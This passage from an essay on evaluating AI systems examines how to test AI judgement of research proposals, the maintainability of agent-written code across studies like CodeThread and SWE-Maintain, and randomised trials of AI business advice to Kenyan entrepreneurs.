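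Baig and colleagues can reply that the filter for strong confidence removed many of the hasty or poorly informed judgements. They also raised the models' reasoning effort, and only Fable 5 clearly improved. However, more reasoning can't supply facts that a model lacks, which it might have learned by searching for earlier work or running a small pilot.

The human advantage seems to depend on discussion. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to scores from before the discussions, agreement was 46% on pairs from the same question and 59% on pairs from different questions. The filters select different pairs before and after discussion, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the models' scores. Even so, TASTE shows at most that models do worse than researchers who have talked to a colleague, not that they do worse than a researcher working alone.

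Short reviews are at least realistic. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in the fellowship's first selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute the second result partly to good AI proposals and partly to the limits of quick human review.

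### Testing the labels against outcomes

To test whether the experts' preferences should be the standard, researchers could choose pairs of proposals at random, have people carry out both projects in each pair, and check whether the one the experts preferred turned out better. The sample should include pairs the experts disagreed about as well as pairs from the benchmark.

The closest existing study gives reason to doubt that experts' scores of a research idea predict scores of the finished work. In the 43 projects that Si and colleagues commissioned, the correlation between experts' overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These estimates are rough, and the experts, unlike those for TASTE, had not discussed their scores.

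If the labels are right 87% of the time, about 12 independent pairs would distinguish them from coin flips, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. At the fellowship's scale of two people for four months, those 24 projects would take 16 person-years and up to $1.4 million in computing. Ruling out the possibility that shared mistakes reduce accuracy to 65% would take about 31 pairs, or 41 person-years. AI agents could reduce the work by doing the engineering, provided they were equally good at both projects in a pair.

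The tester would also need to decide in advance what counts as a better outcome. If two experts disagree about whether a technique will work in new settings, each can forecast a probability before the experiment and receive a Brier score afterwards. But the experiment would not settle a disagreement about whether the result matters for future AI systems.

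## Code maintainability: running the next change now

It can take years to learn whether a program is easy to maintain, but researchers can get some of the evidence early by having someone change the program now. When human developers did this, there was no clear difference between code written with AI help and code written without it. But in two experiments, AI agents succeeded about five percentage points less often when they built on an agent's code instead of a person's. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether this gap remains once the code passes all its tests. They also cover only one or two further changes, so the effects that build up over years are still unknown.

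### Tests and maintainers

Developers usually check new code by running tests, which compare what the code does with what it should do. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark for coding agents, also uses tests to check agents' solutions to 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its patch (its proposed change to the code) passes the tests.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the projects would accept these patches. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches from five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate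 of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

Only some of the rejections were about maintainability. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The test was also stricter than ordinary code review, because the models couldn't revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

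A maintainer who rejects a working patch because the code is messy is predicting that it will cause trouble later. That prediction is a noisy opinion, since these maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that had been merged into their own projects. To check the prediction, a tester has to see what happens when somebody changes the code.

### Giving the code to another developer

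The most direct test of maintainability is to give the code to someone new, ask for a change and see how long it takes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working versions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and extended the recipe search again without AI.

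The median time in the second phase was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI group's code, so the difference could easily be due to chance. An automated score for code quality averaged 8.49 out of 10 in the AI group and 8.44 in the group without AI. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both groups.

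The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was 57%, and only 17% for a small effect. The times are also imprecise because nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates.

Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made people give up, the completion times would not show it. But the two groups ended up similar in size (40 and 35), which is some evidence against a large effect.

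The people who used AI in the first phase already preferred working that way, and they included more Java beginners. Random assignment in the second phase can't remove these differences, because they concern who wrote the original code. Borg and colleagues adjusted for Java skill in one analysis and still found no clear effect on completion time.

The participants worked between October 2024 and January 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and the tools have changed since then. Nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so the result is evidence about developers who supervise an AI assistant and may not apply to code that an agent writes alone.

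### The same task from two starting points

A tester can give an AI agent the same task twice, once in code written by a human and once in code written by an agent. If each attempt begins in a fresh session, the agent won't remember its first solution, as a human developer would. The task is the same both times, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between the attempts.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built such pairs from existing benchmarks, using a method they call CodeThread. They started with a project as it was before its developers fixed a known problem. They deleted the contents of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept a rewrite only if it passed all the tests that the original code passed and had not already fixed the known problem. The same agent then tried to fix the problem,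 once in the original code and once in the rewritten code.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent worked on agent-written code instead of human code:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (Python bugs) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bugs in seven languages) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
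| SWE-bench Pro (larger changes) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from a 45.2% success rate to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The FeatBench figures come from only 16 tasks, so each task changes the result by about six percentage points.

Patel and colleagues ran each attempt only once, and agents can succeed or fail by luck. But luck should affect both kinds of code equally. In 454 of the roughly 2,500 pairs, the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64% of those it succeeded from the human code. Across all pairs, this amounts to a drop of about five percentage points in the success rate.

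The researchers then looked for features of the code that would explain the drop. Software engineers have long measured maintainability automatically, for example by counting lines, penalising deeply nested instructions, or counting the independent paths through a function (cyclomatic complexity). The researchers calculated four such measures for the rewritten code, and none helped to predict which starting point would lead to failure.

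The best clue in the code was a change in how it handled errors or unexpected input. For example, a human-written function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with a default value. When a rewrite contained such a change, the odds that the agent would succeed only from the human code were 1.83 times as high. However, an AI judge examined 262 pairs in which only the human code had led to success and traced the failure to a difference in the agent's rewrite in just 21% of them, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

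### When agents inherit their own work

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which contains 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once from code that contains the developers' earlier changes and once from code that contains its own. The agent never sees the tests.

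One sequence comes from a library that reads patch files. The first task was to add a function that accepts a patch as a string. The developer wrapped the string so that the library would read it like a file. Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, split the string into lines instead. This removed the line endings, and its version failed the tests. The second task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. Claude Code wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developer's code, but it reused its line-splitting method and failed when it started from its own.

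To score a pair, let *Y* be 1 if the agent solves the new task and 0 if it doesn't. The pair's score is

*Y* (from the agent's own code) − *Y* (from the developers' code)

which is 0 − 1 = −1 in this example. If the agent succeeds from both starting points or fails from both, the score is 0. The average over all pairs is the cost of building on the agent's own work.

Across 1,996 pairs, covering five coding systems with two models each, agents on average solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when starting from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The success rate was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. Pan and colleagues also ran the first task of each sequence twice, starting from identical code both times. Those success rates differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

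They also used a stricter definition of success, in which the code has to pass the tests from all earlier tasks as well as the new ones. The next table divides the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed some of those earlier tests before the new task began:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Strict success from developers' code | Strict success from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
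| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

The 1.9% figure is low partly by definition, because to succeed the agent had to repair an old failure that nobody had told it about. The last column is more informative because it counts only the new task. Agents did clearly worse there when they inherited failures, and only slightly worse when they didn't.

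Many of the inherited failures came from unfinished work. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change on the previous task. In another 26%, the tests relied on names or functions that the agent's code didn't provide in the expected form. A team that ran these tests would have noticed both problems before accepting the code, so the overall drop overstates the harm from code that a careful team would accept.

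For a cleaner comparison, Pan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the starting code passed all earlier tests and they could confirm that the agent's earlier work hadn't already solved the new task. In these 619 pairs, strict success was 2.7 points higher when agents started from their own code than from the developers' (interval −0.5 to +6.1). They concluded that agent-written code that passes its earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. On the new task alone, though, agents did 1.1 points worse from their own code (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a small handicap remains possible.

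### Why the two studies disagree

Agents in CodeThread did about five points worse on agent-written code, even though every rewrite had passed its tests. Chance could account for some of the disagreement with SWE-Maintain. If we treat CodeThread's pairs as independent, the 95% interval for its drop is about 3.5 to 6.8 points. SWE-Maintain's results are consistent with a drop of up to 3.8 points when only the new task is scored, so the two ranges just overlap. But agents in CodeThread also had to keep existing tests passing, which makes its measure more like SWE-Maintain's strict one. SWE-Maintain's results on that measure make a drop of more than half a point unlikely.

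The type of code may matter more. The 647 pairs in which the agent's code passed its earlier tests came from relatively easy sequences. When agents started from the developers' code, their strict success rate was 54% in these pairs, compared with 24% in the rest. The changes in SWE-Maintain are also small, which leaves little room for bad design decisions. The median change is 17 lines in one file, and the median project has about 1,700 lines of Python.

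CodeThread includes larger projects and changes than SWE-Maintain, and every follow-on problem depends on functions that the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to earlier ones. The drop in CodeThread was largest for refactoring tasks, which reorganise existing code, at 8.2 points on average, compared with 4.1 points for bug fixes. Both results could be right if poor design mainly hurts agents when they have to rework the affected code extensively.

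The two studies also partly disagree about what counts as a maintenance problem. Suppose an agent's function ignores a missing value that should cause an error. The existing tests don't check for this, so the function passes them, then fails a test written for the next task. CodeThread counts this as a maintenance problem, but it could also be called an old bug that the first tests missed. If so, much of the trouble in both studies comes from code that does the wrong thing rather than code that is hard to read or modify. The AI judge's figure of 21% suggests that such bugs explain only a minority of the failures in CodeThread.

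The comparison may have favoured the human code because the original projects are public. A model trained on both a project and its later fix could find that fix easier to apply to the original code. Pan and colleagues argue that, in their study, this familiarity would also have given the human code an advantage in the pairs without inherited failures, but they found no advantage there. Patel and colleagues did no similar check.

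The studies also used different models, so newer agents may write better code than those in CodeThread. Running both designs with the same models on the same projects, with several attempts at each task, would tell these explanations apart.

### Passing tests as an early measure

Passing tests is a surrogate outcome for maintainability. It meets Prentice's condition if, once we know that code passes its tests, knowing who wrote it doesn't help us predict how the next change will go. SWE-Maintain's results roughly fit this condition, but CodeThread's don't.

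Pan and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests from earlier tasks after every change an agent makes. Their results support this advice, since agents almost never repaired failures they inherited. They also suggest that teams don't need to review agent code for style or structure to protect later maintenance, as long as those tests pass. One of their own examples makes this second suggestion harder to accept.

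In that example, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had made the necessary definitions available to the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. On the third task, the agent's version failed eight of ten tests because newer code relied on definitions that version lacked. The newer code came from the project's real history, so it had been written for the developer's version. A team working with the agent's version might have noticed the problem sooner, though not from the tests for the first two tasks.

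Measuring the code's structure is not yet a good alternative. Pan and colleagues tested six properties, including the size and complexity of the agent's earlier change. None predicted when building on its own code would make the agent fail a task it could solve from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but CodeThread found a similar result in a larger sample.

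### Longer sequences

Small design mistakes may matter more after many changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages. The agent writes a program from scratch, then extends its own code at each later stage. In one problem, the program first searches Python files for matching text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds its first version around Python may have to rewrite much of it later.

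None of the 15 models tested solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages, but it passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8%. Here too, many of the failures came from earlier work.

They also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They gave each function a weight:

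weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have a weight of 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 together. The program's erosion is 200 / 400 = 0.5. If a developer keeps adding special cases to the large function, erosion rises.

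Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, compared with 53% of 473 human-run Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects. The comparison is rough because the human projects weren't written for the same 36 problems, and some had been through years of review and use.

Higher erosion also doesn't prove that the code was harder to extend. The pass rate on the most basic tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but the later stages may have been harder. SlopCodeBench doesn't have agents repeat a stage starting from clean code, so it can't separate the difficulty of the stage from the effect of the code the agent inherited.

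When Orlanski and colleagues told three models to avoid verbose and overcomplicated code, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models, that share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This is another reason for caution, because it shows that a model can improve the early measure without getting better at later stages. It doesn't show that cleaner code is useless, since the instructions may have distracted the models from the task.

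SWE-CI, another 2026 benchmark, also has agents make a series of changes to a project. According to Patel and colleagues, it treats the share of tests that pass late in the series as evidence of how well the early decisions supported later work. As with SlopCodeBench, a single series can't show whether an agent failed because of its earlier code or because the later task was hard. Running each task a second time from the developers' code, as in SWE-Maintain, would help separate these causes. Orlanski and colleagues add that SWE-CI takes its tasks from public projects, which models may have seen in training.

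### Watching real projects

Researchers can also follow AI-written code in projects that people use. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) identified about 302,600 commits (saved changes to a project's code) explicitly marked as involving AI, in 6,299 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They ran automated checkers on the code before and after each commit and found that the commits had introduced 484,366 issues. About 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which can make code harder to maintain but don't usually stop it from working. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

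The survival rate didn't fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, 19.4% for those six to nine months old and 22.8% for older ones. Each age group contains different issues from different commits, so the figures don't show how quickly developers remove a typical issue.

Unlike the experiments, this evidence covers what happens in practice over months, but it doesn't measure how much harm the surviving issues do. An unused variable may stay in a file for ten years without causing anyone trouble, and the survival rate still counts it as a surviving issue. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, an AI agent's commit used a variable that didn't exist, which made the program crash whenever it reached that line. The survival rate counts this issue as resolved because the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

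To estimate how much time an issue took up in total, a researcher would need to know how often it got in someone's way and how much time it took up each time. A project's history records neither. Liu and colleagues also count an issue as resolved if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file, so some issues disappear from the count without anyone fixing them. When they checked 99 issues by hand, about 14% were false alarms, and in about 15% of cases the tracking was wrong about whether the issue had survived.

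We also don't know whether 22.7% is high, because Liu and colleagues had no human code to compare it with. Developers often use AI without leaving a record, so the researchers couldn't be sure that any commit was free of it. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748) but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

Comparing projects comes a little closer to measuring the extra maintenance work. Borg and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects, which estimated the effect of adopting the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up considerably, but complexity and automated warnings also increased, and the early gains in speed tended to give way to more maintenance work. This design can show a change in a project's overall pace, but not which AI-written code caused the extra work.

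### Changes that nobody has asked for yet

An experiment on the next change also depends on which change the tester chooses. Suppose a developer can write a search tool for Python files in two hours, or spend five hours on a design that makes it easy to add other languages. If someone later asks for a second language, the quick version needs ten more hours and the flexible version needs one. A tester who tries that change will prefer the flexible version, which takes 6 hours in total instead of 12. If nobody ever asks for it, the quick version was the better choice. With a probability *p* that someone asks, the expected totals are

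quick: 2 + 10*p*  flexible: 5 + *p*

so the flexible version is better only if *p* is greater than one-third. Running the change now reveals the ten hours and the one hour, but not *p*.

Pan and colleagues found an example of this dependence. An agent's earlier change was more likely to help with the next task if it touched functions the next task needed. They could measure this only because they already knew the next task.

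Taking changes from a project's history also causes selection bias, because the history contains the changes that developers managed to complete. If a program's design made an improvement so difficult that everyone gave up, there is no finished change to turn into a benchmark task. These may be the cases where poor maintainability does the most harm.

### Years of changes and the people who make them

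The experiments are also short compared with the life of a program. In SWE-Maintain, the drop on the new task grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. If it grew by the same amount with each task, it would pass 25 points by the ninth, but two measurements are too few to tell whether it would level off as developers repaired old mistakes. A tester could run a much longer series of tasks, but such a series, like the strategy game in ForecastBench-Sim, would leave out much of what happens in reality, such as developers leaving or outside software changing.

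The amount of code may become a problem before its quality does. One participant in the experiment by Borg and colleagues used AI to add 10,788 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The result had the second-highest quality score in the first phase. Most of the extra lines were comments, tests and a ready-made library, but someone still has to keep all of them up to date.

Developers may also lose their understanding of a program if they let AI do much of the thinking, which Borg and colleagues call "cognitive debt". Their handover experiment couldn't detect this, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. To measure it, researchers could ask developers to return after six months and change a program they had written themselves. If those who had used AI took longer to understand the code again, that would be evidence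 of cognitive debt.

### Will stronger agents make today's costs irrelevant?

If future agents can understand and reorganise a messy program in minutes, the messiness of today's code may not matter much. Some newer models already score better on SlopCodeBench, where erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. However, it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. METR also notes that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code.

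Better agents would probably help most with code that works but is badly organised, because they can compare its behaviour before and after they reorganise it. Code that does the wrong thing is harder to repair when nobody has written down what it should do. An agent that finds a function ignoring missing values can't tell from the code alone whether the author intended that. Most of the measured cost in SWE-Maintain came from code that failed to do what its task required, although its tests and instructions recorded the right behaviour.

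Testers could check whether the extra work of changing agent-written code shrinks as agents improve. They would store two versions of a program, one written by people and one by an agent, and have each new generation of agents make the same changes to both. They would need to keep those changes private, because an agent that had seen the solutions in training might succeed with either version. If the gap between the versions closed within a few years, a team that leaves all later changes to agents would have less reason to pay for cleaner code now. A team whose developers still need to understand the program would have to repeat the test with people.

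## Strategic advice: the trial with Kenyan business owners

Because nobody can run the same business both with and without an adviser, researchers can test advice by giving an adviser to a random half of several hundred businesses and comparing the two halves' profits. In a Kenyan trial of this kind, an AI adviser had no clear effect on average. Businesses that had been doing well appeared to gain, while weaker ones did worse. A company considering a merger can't run such a trial, because it has only one decision to make and luck can easily outweigh the effect of advice. Researchers have therefore tried other tests: predicting which ventures will succeed, running simulated companies and rating business plans. These measure related skills, but not whether advice improves real decisions.

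### The trial

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. In the summer of 2023, the owners answered three surveys about their revenue and profit. The researchers then randomly gave 322 of them access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which served as a placebo because earlier studies had found that owners rarely use such guides. Since both groups received some help, the AI group had less reason to report better figures out of politeness.

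The assistant's instructions were to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to avoid costly solutions. The owner of a motorcycle parts shop, for example, asked how to win back customers from competitors who charged the same prices. Owners with the assistant received about 24 suggestions on average. The researchers sent four more surveys over the next two months, and 97% of the owners completed all four.

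The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. The table gives the effects on it in standard deviations, which measure how widely the businesses' results varied:

| | Effect of the assistant | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | Unclear |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
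| Stronger half before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

The average effect could be a small loss or a worthwhile gain, and the estimate fell to −0.01 when the researchers trimmed extreme values more heavily. The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, because the interval for the gain includes zero. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a gain of over 15%.

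A difference like this can appear by chance if researchers divide the sample in enough ways. Otis and colleagues registered this split in advance, along with splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a difference. The gap between weaker and stronger businesses had a p-value of 0.013, which rose to 0.03 after they corrected for testing three splits.

Owners reported their own figures, so some may have exaggerated how well they were doing, but that wouldn't easily explain why the weaker businesses with the assistant reported worse results than those without it. The trial's main limits are that it lasted only two months after the assistant's launch and that GPT-4 is now several generations old.

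### What the lottery measures

The assistant made 4,207 different suggestions, and nobody had to decide whether any of them was good. A lottery determined which business owners got the assistant, so the difference between the two groups' average results estimates its effect. This method would work just as well for an adviser far better than any human expert, because the tester only has to measure how much money the businesses make.

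The trial measured the average effect of offering the assistant to business owners, including the roughly one in seven who never used it. Anyone deciding whether to offer it to similar owners needs that average, because some of them wouldn't use it either. But the trial did not separately measure the effect of each piece of advice, such as the advice on loyalty cards or chicken feed.

The randomised result also doesn't show why the assistant helped some owners and harmed others. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Otis and colleagues reported the same effects but suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In later versions, after a fuller analysis of the messages, they conclude that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Both explanations fit the randomised result, because the lottery assigned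 only the assistant, and the owners chose their own questions and actions.

### Advice passes through the person who acts on it

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes these choices. Owners of stronger businesses picked ideas that suited their situation. One internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Owners of weaker businesses more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise. Those changes can lower profits if they don't bring in enough new customers.

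The evidence for this is what owners wrote about recent changes to their businesses. In the weaker half, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. That increase can't easily explain the whole loss. To lower the group's average by 8%, the extra 12 in every 100 owners would each have had to lose about two-thirds of their income (8 / 0.12 ≈ 67%). Some owners who would have offered discounts anyway may have cut prices further, or the assistant may have done harm in other ways.

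The same assistant can get very different scores depending on who uses it. If four-fifths of the owners had resembled the stronger half, the average change would have been about 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 8 = 10.4%, and the assistant would have looked like a success. Someone who rated only the text of the advice would have missed the difference between the groups, because both received much the same suggestions.

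A tester could remove the human filter by letting an AI system run the business. In an example from the paper, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small vending business in its San Francisco office, where it sold items at a loss and gave products away. That failure was clear, but a moderate success would have been hard to interpret with only one shop and no comparison.

### How many businesses a trial needs

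The number of businesses needed in each group depends on how widely profits vary (their standard deviation, *σ*) and on the size of the effect that the tester wants to detect (*δ*):

businesses per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

The values 1.96 and 0.842 set the same error risks as in the earlier formula for choosing between two options. If the standard deviation of profits equals their mean, *σ* / *δ* is 10 for a 10% effect, and the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 100 = 1,570 businesses in each group. Detecting a 5% effect would take four times as many, about 6,280.

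In Kenya, profits varied even more than that. Before the trial, monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings, with a standard deviation of 23,420, about 1.2 times the mean. At that ratio, a simple comparison needs about 2,250 businesses in each group to detect a 10% effect, but the trial had about 320 per group. Otis and colleagues improved precision by surveying each owner several times and adjusting for profits before the trial. If past profits have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, the adjustment alone cuts the required number by about half, because past profits explain 0.7² = 49% of the variation in later profits.

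Scoring a single piece of advice takes far more businesses. Suppose researchers randomly decide whether the assistant may suggest discounts, and the suggestion leads 12 more owners in every 100 to offer them. If discounts reduce those owners' profits by 10%, the group's average profit falls by 1.2%. Detecting that would take about 109,000 businesses in each group, even if the standard deviation of profits were no larger than the mean.

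### Later trials

Otis and colleagues don't appear to have published results for the Kenyan owners beyond the first two months, but other researchers are running longer trials. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in which half of 332 business owners in Kampala have access to an AI mentor for a year. The study ends in December 2027 and will measure sales and profits in several surveys. If the standard deviation of profits equals their mean, a single comparison with 166 owners in each group could reliably detect only an effect of about 31% or more. Repeated surveys should help detect smaller effects, as they did in Kenya. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a similar study in Tanzania that combines generative AI with training by voice.

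A larger trial of a different kind of advice reported big gains. Rembrand Koning, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, and two colleagues studied 515 high-growth startups in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup in the ten-week programme got access to leading AI models and technical training. A random group also got case studies of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. Startups given the case studies were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others.

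The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so a few very successful companies may account for much of the average. The trial tested human advice about how to use AI, so it provides little evidence of how well an AI system advises. But it does show that advice can have an effect large enough to detect in a trial of a few hundred companies.

None of these trials compares an AI adviser with a human one. J-PAL, a network that supports trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes an earlier Kenyan experiment that randomly assigned 372 women with small businesses to three groups, one of which met weekly with successful local owners. A natural next step could be a trial that offers an AI adviser to one group, a human mentor to another and both to a third. David Holtz, another researcher on the Kenyan AI trial, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human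 coaches can help owners use AI advice better.

### Why a merger is different

A company that follows an AI system's advice to merge with a rival produces one result. Suppose the advice raised profit by 10%, and an otherwise similar company didn't merge. If both companies' profits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation as large as the mean, the company that merged will earn more only about 53% of the time. Even if the advice raised profit by half, that company would earn more only about 64% of the time.

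In practice, there is rarely a similar company to compare against. Companies that merge differ from those that don't, and the rival that would have been the best comparison is now part of the merged company. A national policy has the same problem, since there is no identical country that kept the old policy. Results may also take years to appear, and by then they depend on many later decisions.

In principle, researchers could measure an AI adviser's effect on mergers in general by offering it to a random half of several thousand companies considering a merger. But recruiting that many companies would be hard, and most boards would want to choose their own advisers. The AEA RCT Registry lists a more practical trial, in which 300 managers will work on a merger decision in an online exercise, some with AI help and some without. It randomises managers instead of mergers, so no company's profits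 depend on the managers' decisions.

Widespread use can also change what advice is worth. The first internet café in a town to rent out gaming accessories may attract new customers, but if an AI adviser suggests the idea to every café, the cafés will split the same customers. A trial with a few hundred businesses spread across Kenya can't measure this, because most of their competitors don't have the adviser.

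### Predicting which ventures succeed

Even if nobody can measure how advice affects a large decision, testers can check whether a model recognises which ventures are likely to succeed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports the most careful recent test. It used 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund new products. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended. The models read 500-word summaries that left out each product's name and how much it had already raised. They then predicted which of two projects would raise more, for every possible pair in both orders, a total of 870 comparisons.

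The researchers collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and stored them publicly before the outcomes were known. They recruited 346 managers to each make a few of the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
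| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

The models made their predictions before the outcomes were known, so memory can't explain their success. Gemini's lead is unlikely to be pure luck, since several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. But the 870 comparisons all involve the same 30 projects, so they are much weaker evidence than 870 independent comparisons would be. The gap between Gemini and the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Combining the models' predictions with people's didn't improve on the best model alone.

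The money a project raises is only an early measure of success, because a campaign may raise a large sum and then fail to deliver the product. Researchers don't agree on what to measure instead. A table in *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists studies that count a startup as successful if it raises another round of funding within a year, if somebody buys it, or if it survives for five years. A model could do well on one criterion and badly on another.

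Backtests on older companies cover longer careers. Using *VCBench*, a benchmark built from founders' backgrounds, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) found that leading venture capital firms picked successful founders at 2.9 times, and DeepSeek-V3 at more than six times, the market's rate. Models can score this high by picking very few founders. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that 59% of GPT-5's picks on this benchmark succeeded, but its combined score implies it found only about 4% of the successful founders.

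### An accurate forecaster can be a useless adviser

To predict a business's profit, a forecaster estimates what will happen given everything known about it. To give useful advice, an adviser has to estimate the difference that an action would make:

value of an action = expected profit with the action − expected profit without it

In a hypothetical group of 100 food stalls, the 50 beside bus stations each make a profit of 40,000 shillings a month and the other 50 each make 10,000. A forecaster who knows this can predict every stall's profit perfectly. But the owners can't move their stalls, so the forecaster advises them to repaint their signs, which doesn't change their profits. A second adviser can't tell which stalls will earn more, but suggests selling cold drinks, which adds 10% to every stall's profit. The forecaster would win a prediction contest, but a randomised trial would show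 that only the second adviser's advice raises profits.

The Kickstarter test could have the same weakness. A model might correctly predict that experienced teams raise more money without knowing anything that would help an inexperienced team. Prediction is much more useful to an investor who only chooses among existing ventures and doesn't need to know how to improve them. But many investors also advise the companies they fund, so some of the leading firms' success in *VCBench* may come from helping founders after picking them.

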